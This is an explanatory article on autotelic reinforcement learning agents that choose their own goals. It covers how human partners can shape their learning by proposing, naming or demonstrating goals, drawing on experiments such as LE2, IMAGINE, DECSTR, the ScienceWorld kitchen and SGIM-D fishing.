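# Human-Proposed Goals and Shared Curricula for Agents That Set Their Own Goals

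## Agents that set their own goals, and where a person can step in

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It observes its surroundings, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Normally an engineer writes the rule that produces the reward, so the agent becomes good at the task the engineer had in mind. An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, goal) learns without an outside reward. It picks its own goals, tries to reach them, judges by its own test whether it succeeded, and learns from the result.

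The idea of agents that set their own goals comes from developmental robotics, a field that models how infants learn. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) combined it with modern reinforcement learning. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) still uses the 2020 paper's definition of autotelic agents as those that learn to represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals.

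An agent that chooses everything for itself may learn things nobody has any use for. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, wrote that an agent with no regard for human needs "would be useless, perhaps even dangerous". They proposed agents that keep choosing their own goals while people influence the choice through ordinary teaching. The most direct influence is goal injection, in which a person adds a goal to those the agent can choose from. Despite the similar name, this is different from goal hijacking, an attack on language-model agents described in *Navigating the Risks* (2024), in which an adversary diverts an agent from its intended purpose. The person who supplies goals or feedback is called the agent's social partner. In many experiments the social partner is a program that stands in for a person, and the results do not automatically carry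 over to real teachers.

### The loop

In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulated household. The agent reads a description of the room and picks written commands, such as turning on the sink or moving a cup to the stove. Its goals are phrases such as "a substance called water".

The agent's repertoire is the set of goals it currently knows and can choose to practise. At the start of each round of practice, called an episode, a rule called the goal sampler picks a goal from the repertoire. The agent then chooses its actions using its goal-conditioned policy, a single learned rule that takes the current state and the goal and returns an action. Because the agent uses the same policy for every goal, it can use what it learns about finding a cup while pursuing one goal for the others. In the kitchen, an episode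 ends when the agent succeeds or has taken 30 actions.

The agent checks for itself whether it has succeeded. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair $(z_g, R_g)$, where $z_g$ is a compact description of the goal and $R_g$ is a function that measures progress towards it. The policy takes the description as input, and the function replaces the engineer's reward. In the kitchen, the agent has reached its goal if the phrase appears word for word in the description of the room. Other agents measure the distance between a block and its target position, or learn a classifier that recognises when a sentence is true of the scene.

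Most early attempts fail, and an agent learns almost nothing from a failure alone. Hindsight relabelling addresses this by treating what the attempt did achieve as if it had been the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same movement would have scored had the net stood further to the right, and the player can learn from that. In the paper's algorithm, the agent stores each episode in memory twice, once with the original goal and once with, say, the final state as the goal. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent takes but not how the world responds to them. The method requires an "off-policy" learning algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose.

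The smallest experiment shows how much relabelling helps. The state is a string of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random string into a random target string, with a reward of −1 for every step on which the two differ. At 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that explores by chance practically never sees any reward but −1. A standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it easily solved the task up to 50.

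After relabelling, the agent updates its policy on a batch of remembered steps. If the episode turned up a goal it had not met before, that goal joins the repertoire and the sampler can draw it from then on. Teodorescu and colleagues write the quantity that the agent maximises as a sum over the goals discovered so far:

$$\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_a} \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g)} \left[ \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, g) \right]$$

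Here $\mathcal{G}_a$ is the repertoire, $\tau$ is one attempt by the policy $\pi$ at goal $g$, $R$ is 1 when the goal holds and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ slightly discounts later success. Since an episode ends on success, each term is roughly the agent's chance of reaching that goal, reduced the longer it takes.

The sum in the formula has one term per known goal, so a goal that a person adds changes what the agent tries to maximise. A goal outside the repertoire contributes nothing, however much the designers care about it. The designers would like the sum to run over every possible goal, but the agent cannot compute that sum because it does not yet know all the goals. Only the experimenter can compute it, afterwards, to measure what the agent learned.

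### Two ways to draw a goal, and the limit they share

The simplest goal sampler is uniform, giving every goal in the repertoire the same chance. It wastes practice on goals the agent always reaches and on goals it cannot reach yet, because it ignores the agent's record. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) makes the same point about current agents.

The common alternative weights goals by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a goal. Goals whose success rate is changing get more practice, and goals whose rate is flat get less, whether that rate is high or low. Most versions use the size of the change regardless of direction, so goals the agent is forgetting also get more practice; *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) describes it this way too. Picking goals of middling difficulty, where the agent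 succeeds about half the time, can waste practice. Colas and colleagues point out that the agent may succeed half the time because of chance in the environment, in which case more practice teaches nothing. Learning progress on such a goal is close to zero, so it is rarely sampled. *HERAKLES* (2025) applies the method to an agent built on a language model, and estimates the learning progress of each goal from the agent's current state before drawing one.

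Uniform sampling and sampling by learning progress both choose only among goals the agent has already encountered, because the first needs a list to draw from and the second needs a history of attempts. The agent sometimes discovers a new goal while attempting a known one, because it misses, acts at random for a few steps, or keeps exploring after it succeeds. Some agents that handle language can also recombine the words of old goals into new ones. Without that ability, an agent finds new goals only by accident, and they are close to what it can already do.

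How much this matters depends on how hard the interesting goals are to reach. Teodorescu and colleagues ran a random agent in the kitchen for 800,000 steps. It came across an open, empty freezer 4,975 times, water 473 times, and a running sink with water in it 68 times. It never reached any of the hard goals, which all require the agent to get water first and then, for instance, freeze or boil it. The basic learning agent, with a uniform sampler and a program as social partner, did better, averaging 50.5 ± 47.5 on the hard goals across ten runs. A spread that wide suggests that some runs mastered these goals while others made almost no progress. The researchers attribute it to early luck, because an agent that happens to reach the easy goals early has far longer to build on them. A version that favoured goals of intermediate difficulty and kept exploring after each attempt raised the average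 to 76.4, so a better sampler does help once the agent has learned the easier goals.

In *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia, Serris and colleagues (2022) found a harder limit using a simulated robot arm and five blocks. The arm can physically reach about 70,000 distinct arrangements, and every episode starts with all the blocks on the table. Practising alone with a uniform sampler, the agent never discovered a stack of four or five. It found two towers of two, and a small pyramid beside a tower of two, but could not learn to build them reliably. A learning-progress sampler did better but still fell well short of the whole space, even though the researchers had sorted its goals into the same classes they used for testing. This is one environment with one kind of agent, and it does not prove that no sampler could cover the whole space, but it shows that a person might help with arrangements the agent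 fails to discover or learn alone.

### Where a person can act

The first point in the loop where a person can step in is the agent's repertoire of goals. They can add a goal the agent has never encountered, provided the agent can represent it and check whether it has been achieved. This option is limited for many agents because engineers often fix the space of possible goals in advance (all positions on a table, for example), so a person can only choose a goal within that space.

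In educational psychology, the best candidates for new goals lie in what Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) called the zone of proximal development, the range of things a learner can do with help but not yet alone. The zone moves as the learner improves, so a good teacher has to keep adjusting what to offer. For an autotelic agent, the nearest equivalent is a goal one short step beyond a stepping stone, which is a goal the agent can already reach. In Help Me Explore, the teaching method Akakzia and colleagues named their paper after, the social partner suggests goals of this kind.

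A goal far outside the zone does less harm than one might expect. Teodorescu and colleagues gave one agent a fixed list that mixed their 14 goals with 100 impossible ones, requests for substances with made-up names. It scored 67.7 on the real goals, within the noise of the basic agent's 71.9. Pursuing the impossible goals still made the agent move about the kitchen and do varied things, and it learned from some of them through relabelling. An impossible suggestion from a person uses up practice time, but with hindsight relabelling the agent may still learn something from the attempt.

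The social partner can next step in after the attempt, by naming something the agent has just done. This is hindsight relabelling with a person choosing the label. Sigaud and colleagues give the example of a tutor who remarks "you grasped a red rose", which the agent can then take up as a goal. The partner's choice of what to name matters a great deal. The kitchen agents scored an average of 4.2 on the partner's list of goals when the program acting as partner named nothing and the agent drew its goals from that list. They scored 0 when the program named everything the agent had achieved. The agent had then accumulated some 50,000 goals, including containers inside containers inside containers, and the few useful ones disappeared from its practice.

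A person can also show an outcome instead of describing it. The usual technique adds the demonstrator's recorded movements to the agent's memory as though they were the agent's own. Sigaud and colleagues object that this assumes the two have the same body and point of view, which a human teacher and a robot do not. They propose that the agent instead infer the demonstrator's goal and find its own way to achieve it, which is closer to what children do.

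A person can also influence the sampler, changing how often the agent practises each goal without changing the repertoire. They can ask for a particular goal now, or compare two states the agent has reached and say which looks more promising. When person and agent both influence the order of practice, the result is a mixed-initiative curriculum, which the robot Leonardo followed with human teachers as early as the 2000s. The human share of practice is the fraction of episodes aimed at goals that came from a person. This share doesn't fully determine what the agent learns from, because the agent also samples from its memory. In the kitchen, an agent that replayed its memories in proportion to how many it had of each goal scored 50.3, against 71.9 for one that gave every goal an equal chance of replay. A person's goals are likely to be rare at first, so the agent can neglect them in replay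 even after it has practised them.

Finally, a person can arrange the environment. Andrychowicz and colleagues at first could not train a simulated arm to lift a box to a point in the air. They succeeded after they recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box and started half the training episodes from there. They later discovered that the trick was unnecessary if the target was sometimes on the table and sometimes in the air. Both fixes are a kind of teaching that doesn't involve directly changing the policy or the reward. Other researchers use a program to arrange the environment. In one system that Sigaud and colleagues describe, a simulated tutor sets out the objects the agent needs for its goal and adds some distracting ones.

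### Widening and narrowing

People intervene in this loop either to widen what the agent can do, so that it reaches goals it would never have met alone, or to narrow what it practises, so that it becomes good at what a particular person wants. The literature often doesn't distinguish these aims, and the same act can serve either one. Suggesting that the kitchen agent fill a cup opens up goals that need water, and it also directs practice towards boiling water if that is what the person wants.

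The kitchen agent with 50,000 goals shows how far apart the two can be. Counted by goals discovered, it is probably the most accomplished agent in the experiment. On the goals the partner cared about it scored nothing. (The researchers stopped it after 400,000 steps, half the training the others had, but with a score of zero the missing half is unlikely to explain the gap.)

Widening can be measured by how many distinct states the agent visits, how evenly it covers them, or how often it succeeds on a broad set of test goals fixed in advance. Akakzia and colleagues used the last measure, with 24 arrangements from each of 11 classes, or 264 goals in all. These classes leave out much of the space, and the researchers chose them partly because people can easily describe them, so even this measure is biased towards human preferences. Colas and colleagues raise the same concern about any set of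 test goals that an experimenter chooses.

An evaluation of narrowing should measure the success rate on the person's own goals, compare it with that of the same agent without the person's help, and weigh it against the number of interventions the person had to make. It should also report the human share of practice, though this isn't a measure of success, since an agent can spend half its episodes on a person's goals and still fail at all of them. Finally, it should record how the agent performs on its other goals, because an agent that masters three requested goals and forgets thirty others has narrowed in a way the person may not have intended.

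## Adding goals by naming and describing them

Parents more often teach a small child by talking about what the child has just done than by giving a command and then a reward. A social partner can teach an autotelic agent the same way, by describing an outcome that the agent then adopts as a goal. This is easier than giving instructions because the teacher only has to recognise an achievement afterwards and needn't know in advance what the agent could do. In all the experiments below, though, the partner is a program that follows rules its designers wrote.

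### How a sentence becomes a goal

Lair, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning*, built an agent called LE2 (for Language Enhanced Exploration) that starts with no goals and no way of judging success. It controls a simulated arm with three joints, which can use two sticks to pick up two objects, each of which needs its own stick. The partner program has a list of 51 sentences, from "Shift the hand to the left" to "Move the magnet to the top right area", and a test for each. A round of learning goes like this:

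1. The agent picks a goal from its repertoire, or random noise while the repertoire is empty, and attempts it.
2. The partner checks the final state and returns every sentence on its list that is true of it.
3. The agent turns each sentence into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words. These come from GloVe, a ready-made table in which words with similar uses have similar vectors. If the sentence is new, it joins the repertoire.
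4. The agent stores the final state with each of those sentences as an example of success. It also stores the state with every sentence in its repertoire that the partner did *not* return, as an example of failure.
5. Every so often the agent trains a classifier on these examples. The classifier takes a state and a goal vector and outputs whether the state achieves the goal.
6. The agent updates its policy with hindsight relabelling, using the classifier to find which goals a remembered step achieved.

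The sentence vector is the goal description $z_g$ from the definition in the previous section, and the classifier is the function $R_g$. An engineer normally supplies both. Here the agent learns the classifier from examples, so in principle the partner could be anyone who can look at the scene and describe it. Lair and colleagues make this point but did not test it with a person.

To measure how much learning the check hurt performance, the researchers trained a second agent that used the partner's exact tests as its reward. That agent's average success rate over all 51 goals peaked at 98%. The agent with the learned check kept pace on the easier half of the goals, then fell behind, but eventually mastered almost all of them. The researchers attributed the delay to inaccurate early predictions, because the classifier has few examples of a newly discovered goal. The classifier's score on all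 goals together was nearly perfect from the start, but its scores on individual goals took about 80,000 episodes to reach that level.

Step 4 is the fragile part because the partner never tells the agent that it failed, so the agent treats silence as failure. That is safe when the partner is a program that reports every success. But a person may not bother to mention, for the tenth time, that the hand has moved left, and the classifier would then be trained on a success labeled as a failure. Failures also make up as much as 95% of the examples for some goals, so the researchers had to make sure that at least 20% of the training examples were successes.

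The partner's sentences also affect what the agent practises. LE2's goal sampler gives each goal $g$ a value:

$$\text{value}(g) = \sum_i p(d_i \mid g, \pi)\cdot\frac{1}{n_i}$$

Here $p(d_i \mid g, \pi)$ is how often recent attempts at $g$ earned the description $d_i$, and $n_i$ is how many times the partner has given that description. Grabbing an object has a higher value than moving the hand to the right, because an agent holding an object often does something the partner has rarely described.

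### Goals that nobody described

Some of the same researchers then built IMAGINE, which can also make up goals from the sentences it has received. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) tests it in a two-dimensional simulated world of animals, plants, furniture, water and food. The agent can move around, pick things up, and make living things grow by bringing them supplies. Animals grow with either food or water, plants only with water. The partner describes outcomes in sentences such as "you grasp red door", and the agent drops the "you" to get a goal. Of the 256 achievable goals, the researchers kept 64 off the partner's list to use as a test.

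IMAGINE makes up goals by swapping words. If two known sentences differ in exactly one word, the agent treats the two words as interchangeable. For example, if it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". Once this is switched on, the agent takes half of its goals from sentences the partner has used and half from recombined ones.

IMAGINE succeeded on the held-out goals 76% of the time with recombined goals and 51% of the time without them. Both figures are averages over ten runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The success rate on the goals the partner described was about 95%.

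Most of the held-out goals involve growing plants, and the gain comes from practising them. The partner describes animals growing but never plants. Before the agent starts recombining sentences, it brings a plant food or water with equal probability, as it would for an animal. Its learned success check, however, already recognises a plant that has grown. Once recombination makes "grow green tree" a goal the agent can practise, it gets a reward from its own check only when it brings water, so it gradually shifts to water without anyone correcting it.

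This depends on the success check working for sentences the partner never used. In a separate test on 50,000 recorded attempts, the check had an F1 score (which penalises both false alarms and misses) of 0.98 on sentences from the partner's list and 0.64 on held-out ones. The check used a network that processes each object separately with the same weights. With a policy network that takes in the whole scene at once, recombined goals brought no gain (15% with them, 17% without).

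The quality of the made-up sentences matters too. The word-swapping rule produces 136 new sentences from the partner's full list, and 56 of them are among the 64 held-out goals. The rest include nonsense such as "go bottom top" and meaningful but impossible requests such as growing a lamp, and the agent does try to grow furniture. When the researchers doubled the number of useless sentences, the improvement was no longer statistically significant. Random strings of known words didn't help.

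### Learning the words after the skills

*Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) reversed the order. Its agent, DECSTR, controls a simulated robot arm with three blocks. It represents an arrangement as nine yes-or-no facts, such as whether the red block is above the green one. Only 35 of the possible combinations can physically occur. DECSTR first discovers and practises these arrangements without language, using a sampler based on learning progress. It mastered all 35, reaching a 95% success rate after about 1.24 million episodes.

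DECSTR introduces language only after the agent has been trained. A program describes 5,000 of the trained agent's attempts, each with one of 102 sentences such as "get red above green". From these the agent learns a generator that takes a sentence and the current arrangement and produces arrangements that would satisfy the sentence, and the agent pursues one of them. DECSTR carried out 89% of single instructions at the first attempt and 99% within five, partly because it can switch to a different arrangement after a failure. On average, about 17 arrangements satisfy an instruction.

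The 5,000 descriptions amount to about 0.4% of the number of practice episodes, whereas LE2's partner describes every episode. This is much less work for a teacher, but it gives the teacher no influence over what the agent learns, because the agent finishes learning its skills before it receives any descriptions. Instructions can only select among those skills. Sigaud and colleagues later scored IMAGINE and DECSTR on a checklist of teachability, giving IMAGINE a partial mark for social tutoring and DECSTR none. Their group includes creators of both agents.

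In a world with 35 arrangements this hardly matters, since the agent learns them all anyway. It would matter in Help Me Explore, which has five blocks and 70,000 arrangements, because an agent practising alone covers only some of them. DECSTR also had help during practice, though not in words. A program started 21% of the episodes with a stack of two blocks and 9% with a stack of three, and in half of all episodes it put a block in the gripper. Without this help the agent did significantly worse.

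Akakzia and colleagues also trained an agent that used the 102 sentences directly as goals from the start, as IMAGINE did but without recombining them. It always succeeded at moving blocks together or apart and consistently failed to stack them, for an overall success rate of 76%. Teaching words and skills together appeared to work less well, but the paper reports 14,000 training episodes for this agent, and unless that is a misprint, it had far less practice than DECSTR. The researchers wanted to combine the two approaches in future work, so that a partner could teach the agent while it is still acquiring skills.

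### How much to name

In LE2 and IMAGINE the partner names everything on its list that the agent has achieved. Teodorescu and colleagues tested what happens when the partner names much more than that, or nothing, in the ScienceWorld kitchen from the previous section, where the tasks are freezing and boiling water. The partner's list has 14 phrases, which run roughly from opening the freezer and turning on the sink, through getting water, to the hard goals that require water first. The agent has about 800 valid commands to choose from at each step, so it rarely reaches the hard goals by luck.

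Because the success check is a word match, the partner only has to choose which phrases to attach to an attempt. It can attach any phrase that was true at some point during the episode.

| Agent | All 14 goals | Hard goals |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: partner names only the 14 useful phrases | 71.9 ± 16.5 | 50.5 ± 47.5 |
| Basic, plus five random actions after each attempt | 80.2 ± 12.4 | 59.1 ± 44.5 |
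| Basic, plus a 50% chance of a second goal after the first | 63.6 ± 19.5 | 38.2 ± 45.0 |
| Both additions | 77.8 ± 8.8 | 55.5 ± 43.6 |
| Both additions, favouring goals of middling difficulty | 87.3 ± 5.0 | 76.4 ± 36.5 |
| Basic, but goals replayed in proportion to how common they are in memory | 50.3 ± 8.8 | 17.2 ± 36.4 |
| Given the 14 phrases and 100 impossible ones from the start | 67.7 ± 16.2 | 42.0 ± 45.2 |
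| Partner names everything achieved (half the training) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Partner names nothing | 4.2 ± 3.3 | 0.0 |

The scores are averages over ten runs. They vary so widely that the differences among the first four agents may be noise, but the failures in the last two rows are not noise.

The silent partner's agent failed because it almost never reached its goals by chance, and without relabelling it learned nothing from its other attempts. It also lacked the basic agent's special replay memory, so the two agents differed in two ways. Replay alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the agent with proportional replay still scored 50.3.

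With the exhaustive partner, the agent rarely replayed the useful goals because they were mixed in with 50,000 others. For each replay, the agent first picks a goal uniformly at random. It then picks an attempt, half the time one that achieved the goal, and finally a step from that attempt, with a 50% chance of the rewarded step if the attempt succeeded. With only the 14 phrases in memory, each comes up about once in 14 draws. With 50,000 goals, the agent would draw one of those 14 only about once in 3,600 draws. The goal sampler has the same problem. The run lasted 400,000 steps, enough for about 13,000 full-length episodes, so the agent couldn't have practised most of its goals even once.

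Diluted replay probably does more harm than wasted attempts. The agent with 100 impossible phrases aimed about 88% of its episodes at goals it could never reach, yet scored nearly as well as the basic agent. An impossible goal takes up no space in replay because it never has a successful attempt, whereas a trivial goal named by the partner always takes up space.

Equal replay matters most for hard goals, where scores fall from 50.5 to 17.2 without it. As the agent masters easy goals, its memory fills with successes and hard goals become relatively rarer there. More refined schemes, such as weighting replay by goal difficulty, made hardly any difference.

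IMAGINE seems to suggest the opposite. When its partner gave only one true and one false sentence per episode instead of all the true ones, the agent lost the advantage it had gained from recombining descriptions. It did only as well on held-out goals as an agent that received full descriptions and never recombined them. But IMAGINE's partner chose from only 192 sentences, all about things a person might care to teach, so even its "exhaustive" descriptions were selective in the way that matters in the kitchen. Together, the two experiments suggest that a partner should keep a short list of things worth teaching and name each one whenever it happens.

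Labelling every episode in the kitchen would take a person at least 74 hours at ten seconds each, because 800,000 steps make at least 26,700 episodes. Colas and colleagues tested IMAGINE with a partner who was present for only a random 10% of episodes, and the agent with recombination matched one that had a full-time partner but no recombination. The agent did significantly better when the partner gave the same amount of feedback in the first 10% of episodes and then left. These results favour teaching early, though each rests on only five runs. Even 10% of IMAGINE's training is nearly 10,000 episodes, because the whole run lasts about 96,000.

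### What naming cannot reach

A partner can only describe what has already happened. LE2 adds a goal to its repertoire the first time it achieves that goal, so a partner who wants the kitchen agent to boil water has to wait until it boils some. Until then, the partner can only make boiling more likely by naming water whenever the agent gets some. The agent then gets better at fetching water, and a few random actions with water at hand are more likely to produce ice or steam.

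IMAGINE is a counterexample, since its agent practised growing plants although the partner never mentioned it. The agent may have watered a plant by accident before, but the recombined sentence made this a goal, and the agent interacted with plants more often afterwards. Recombining the partner's words can therefore add goals that naming alone does not. The partner still has some control over which goals the agent invents, because the agent can only swap words that it has seen in matching sentences.

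The reach is still short. The researchers kept the word "flower" out of every sentence the partner used, and so the agent could never make up a goal about flowers. It also generally failed when they asked it to grasp or grow one. The partner helped with the made-up goals in another way too. At the start of an episode it placed the objects the goal required in the scene, so an agent trying to grow a tree always had a tree and some water. In the kitchen nobody does this, and the agent has to get the water itself. Recombination wouldn't supply the missing vocabulary either, since no rearrangement of phrases about sinks and freezers contains the word "steam". (An agent built on a pre-trained language model already has such words, and people can simply type goals to it.)

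A person could also supply the word before the agent has ever made steam, but that is proposing a goal rather than describing one, and it didn't help much in the kitchen. The agent with 100 impossible phrases also had the phrases for all the hard goals from its first episode. It scored 42.0 on those goals, against 50.5 for the basic agent, which had to discover them by itself. This isn't a clean test, because the impossible phrases took up most of the first agent's attempts, but having the hard goals' phrases early gave it no visible advantage. Proposing goals before the agent reaches them may work better when the agent can already do everything except the last step.

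## Adding goals by demonstration

A person who demonstrates a goal, rather than just naming it, also shows the agent one movement that reaches it, so the agent doesn't have to find a way there from scratch. The demonstrated movement matters most for outcomes the agent would almost never produce by chance.

An agent can copy a demonstrated movement without regard to its purpose, which psychologists call mimicry, or it can try to produce the same result with its own movements, which they call emulation. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2013), in *Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation for Robot Learning of Motor Skills*, illustrate the difference with a tennis coach. A coach who guides your arm through a backhand is teaching a movement, while one who asks you to hit the right corner of the court with any shot you like is teaching an outcome.

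A learner that copies a teacher's movements is limited by how well the teacher moves, and the movements may not suit the learner's body (the correspondence problem). Emulation, or aiming for the same outcome without copying the movement, avoids this, but it helps little until the learner has enough movements to get near the outcome. In *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011) therefore have the teacher show a movement and its outcome together, so that the learner can use either. They add that young children copy even steps that are not obviously necessary, so emulation alone would be a poor model of social learning.

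### How SGIM-D works

Their algorithm is SGIM-D (Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation by Demonstration). In the main experiment, a simulated robot arm swings a fishing rod, and the outcome is the point where the float lands on the water. The robot's goals are all the points in a square that the engineers fixed in advance, so a demonstration cannot add a goal that the robot could not have picked by itself. But a goal is of little use to the robot if it never comes near it, so in practice a demonstration has much the same effect as goal injection.

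The algorithm has two levels. The upper level chooses goals by learning progress, using an existing method for self-exploration called SAGG-RIAC. Since there are infinitely many points on the water, the robot has no useful history with any single one, and it measures progress by region instead. After each attempt it scores its competence $\gamma$. A perfect hit scores 0, and a miss scores minus the distance to the target, as a fraction of the distance between the float's starting position and the target, with −1 as the lowest score. The interest of a region $R$ is

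$$\text{interest}(R) = \frac{1}{\zeta}\left|\sum_{\text{older half}} \gamma \;-\; \sum_{\text{newer half}} \gamma\right|$$

where the sums run over the last $\zeta$ goals attempted in the region. When a region has collected enough goals, the algorithm splits it in two, placing the cut where it best separates fast progress from slow. The goal sampler then favours regions of high interest, sometimes picking a goal there close to the one the robot did worst on. It also draws some goals at random from the whole square.

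At the lower level, the robot looks for movements that reach a goal. A movement consists of 25 numbers: four positions for each of the arm's six joints, and a duration. The robot looks up past movements that landed the float near the goal, blends them, and adjusts the blend by trial and error. If nothing has landed nearby, it is more likely to try a random movement. It stores every movement with the place where the float actually landed, which serves the same purpose as hindsight relabelling.

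A demonstration interrupts this routine. The robot finds the 25 numbers that most closely reproduce the movement it was shown, performs that movement a few times with small random changes, and stores the results in its memory. It also adds the demonstrated landing point to the upper level as a goal, with a score for how well the robot can now reach that point, which changes the interest of the surrounding region. The robot then goes back to choosing its own goals.

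### The fishing experiment

The fishing line, which Nguyen and Oudeyer modelled as 30 hinged segments, makes the task hard to solve by calculation, and the same movement doesn't always land the float in the same place. The teacher, one of the authors, had no experience of fishing. The simulated rod followed a physical robot arm, which the teacher moved by hand to try to drop the float near points on a grid. After a few practice attempts, the teacher recorded 127 demonstrations.

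During the experiment, a program chose which of these recorded human movements to show the robot and when. It gave one demonstration every 30 movements, picked at random from the areas the robot had explored least. Each learner performed 5,000 movements, except the one that only watched. Every 1,000 movements, the researchers measured how close the learner could get to 358 test points spread over the reachable water.

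| Learner | What it does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | Stores the demonstrations and never moves | Highest |
| Random movements | Ignores the teacher | Lower than observation only |
| Self-exploration (SAGG-RIAC) | Chooses its own goals and ignores the teacher | Significantly lower than random |
| Imitation only | Repeats each demonstration, with variations, until the next | About the same as self-exploration |
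| SGIM-D | Copies each demonstration briefly, then chooses its own goals | About half that of random movements |

Nguyen and Oudeyer plot the errors as curves and give a number only for the halving. SGIM-D was ahead from the beginning, and its final error approached the level that the simulation's randomness alone would cause. Imitation and SGIM-D received demonstrations at the same rate, so SGIM-D's advantage must come from what the robot did between demonstrations. The test slightly favours SGIM-D, because the researchers mapped the reachable water from the landing points of several learners, including SGIM-D, so any areas that only SGIM-D reached became part of the test.

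### How demonstrations changed the robot's own choices

The researchers also plotted histograms of where the float landed. Random movements drop it around one spot, because the rod starts close to the water and most movements dip the line straight in. Self-exploration spreads the landings over a much wider area, and SGIM-D spreads them wider still and more evenly. These histograms include the robot's copies of the demonstrations, so by themselves they don't prove that its own choices changed.

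Better evidence comes from a version in which the researchers made each side of the square 100 times longer, so that at most one random goal in 10,000 fell on water the float could reach. The self-exploring robot scattered its goals over the whole square, because it has to try a region several times before it can measure progress there. SGIM-D chose its goals around the reachable area, and its error stayed low. Self-exploration did worse than in the small square, though still better than random movements. Here the demonstrations mostly taught the robot which goals were worth trying.

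An earlier study, *Constraining the Size Growth of the Task Space* (Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer, 2011), produced the same effect with far fewer demonstrations. The teacher was a program with 27 prepared demonstrations, and it gave one lesson every 150 movements, or about 33 in a run. In a square 20 times larger than the standard one, most of the goals SGIM-D set itself were again within reach, while a learner that only explored on its own had not found where the reachable water was.

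The study also shows how a single demonstration can lead a robot to explore a new area. Random movements and self-exploration both left one patch of water unexplored, because only a tiny range of movements can reach it, but SGIM-D explored it well. A demonstration there improved the robot's competence, which raised the region's interest, so the goal sampler kept choosing goals in it. However, this teacher knew the reachable area in advance and controlled the arm with the same parameters as the learner. The later experiment with human recordings dropped both assumptions but used more frequent demonstrations.

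### Which demonstrations help most

*Properties for Efficient Demonstrations to a Socially Guided Intrinsically Motivated Learner* (Nguyen and Oudeyer, 2012) split the recorded human demonstrations into two halves by where the float landed. One half covered the side of the water that random movements often reach, and the other covered the harder side. A robot taught only the harder half did about as well as one taught the full set. A robot taught only the easier half did worse than one with no teacher, though better than random movements. It kept exploring around the demonstrated points and neglected the rest of the water.

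This is the narrowing described earlier, but here it was accidental. The teacher raised the robot's interest in an area where it needed no help, so the goal sampler kept choosing goals there and the robot ended up fishing on one side only. A well-meaning beginner who demonstrates what is easy to demonstrate could cause the same problem. The finding rests on one person's recordings in one task, so it is unclear how often this would happen with other teachers.

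The shape of the movements also matters. The researchers compared the human recordings with two sets from robots that had learned by self-exploration, one selected at random and one containing only movements that reliably land in the same place. All three sets covered the whole reachable area. SGIM-D learned significantly more from the human set than from the random one, and slightly more than from the reliable one. The learner that only watches did better with the robot teachers, whose movements it could reproduce exactly.

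Nguyen and Oudeyer attribute this to the regularity of human movement. In the human recordings, each joint turned steadily in one direction, and the curves had similar shapes, scaled to end at different positions. The robots' movements looked disorganised. A learner that blends stored movements to reach new points should do better when those movements are similar, since the average of two similar swings is a sensible swing. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately, for instance by having a robot teacher use equally regular movements.

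To decide which goal to demonstrate next, Nguyen and colleagues considered the nearest and the farthest goals the learner hadn't reached. Showing the nearest lets the learner develop gradually but may never introduce it to new areas. The farthest is certainly new but may be too difficult to learn from. They chose randomly among the unreached goals instead, and did not test the alternatives against each other.

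### Deciding when to ask

SGIM-D receives lessons at a fixed interval, and the best interval depends on the task. In a simulated air-hockey game, lessons every 10 movements gave the lowest error and lessons every 100 the highest. Nguyen and Oudeyer (2012), in *Interactive Learning Gives the Tempo to an Intrinsically Motivated Robot Learner*, therefore let the robot decide when to request a demonstration. They called this version SGIM-IM, for Socially Guided Intrinsic Motivation with Interactive learning at the Meta level. (The agent in Help Me Explore can ask for help too, but it receives a goal without a movement.)

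SGIM-IM treats the choice between asking and practising alone much as the goal sampler treats the choice between regions. After each episode the robot records how much its competence at the episode's goal improved. It averages the recent improvements separately for episodes with a demonstration and episodes alone, and divides the average for demonstrations by a cost that the engineers set. The probability of asking is then

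$$p_{\text{ask}} = \min\left(0.9,\ \max\left(0.1,\ \frac{w_s}{w_s + w_a}\right)\right), \qquad w_s = \frac{\text{average progress with a demonstration}}{\text{cost}}$$

where $w_a$ is the average progress alone. At the start, when there is nothing to average, the probability is one half.

Suppose a demonstration has a cost of 2, and competence has recently improved by 0.12 per episode with a demonstration and by 0.03 alone. Then $w_s$ is 0.12 / 2 = 0.06, and the robot asks for a demonstration with probability 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.03) = 2/3. If progress with demonstrations later drops to 0.02 while progress alone stays at 0.03, $w_s$ falls to 0.01 and the probability to 1/4. With a cost of 100 and the original rates of progress, the robot would ask with the minimum probability of 1/10. The robot is equally likely to ask or practise alone when the ratio of progress with a demonstration to progress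 alone equals the cost.

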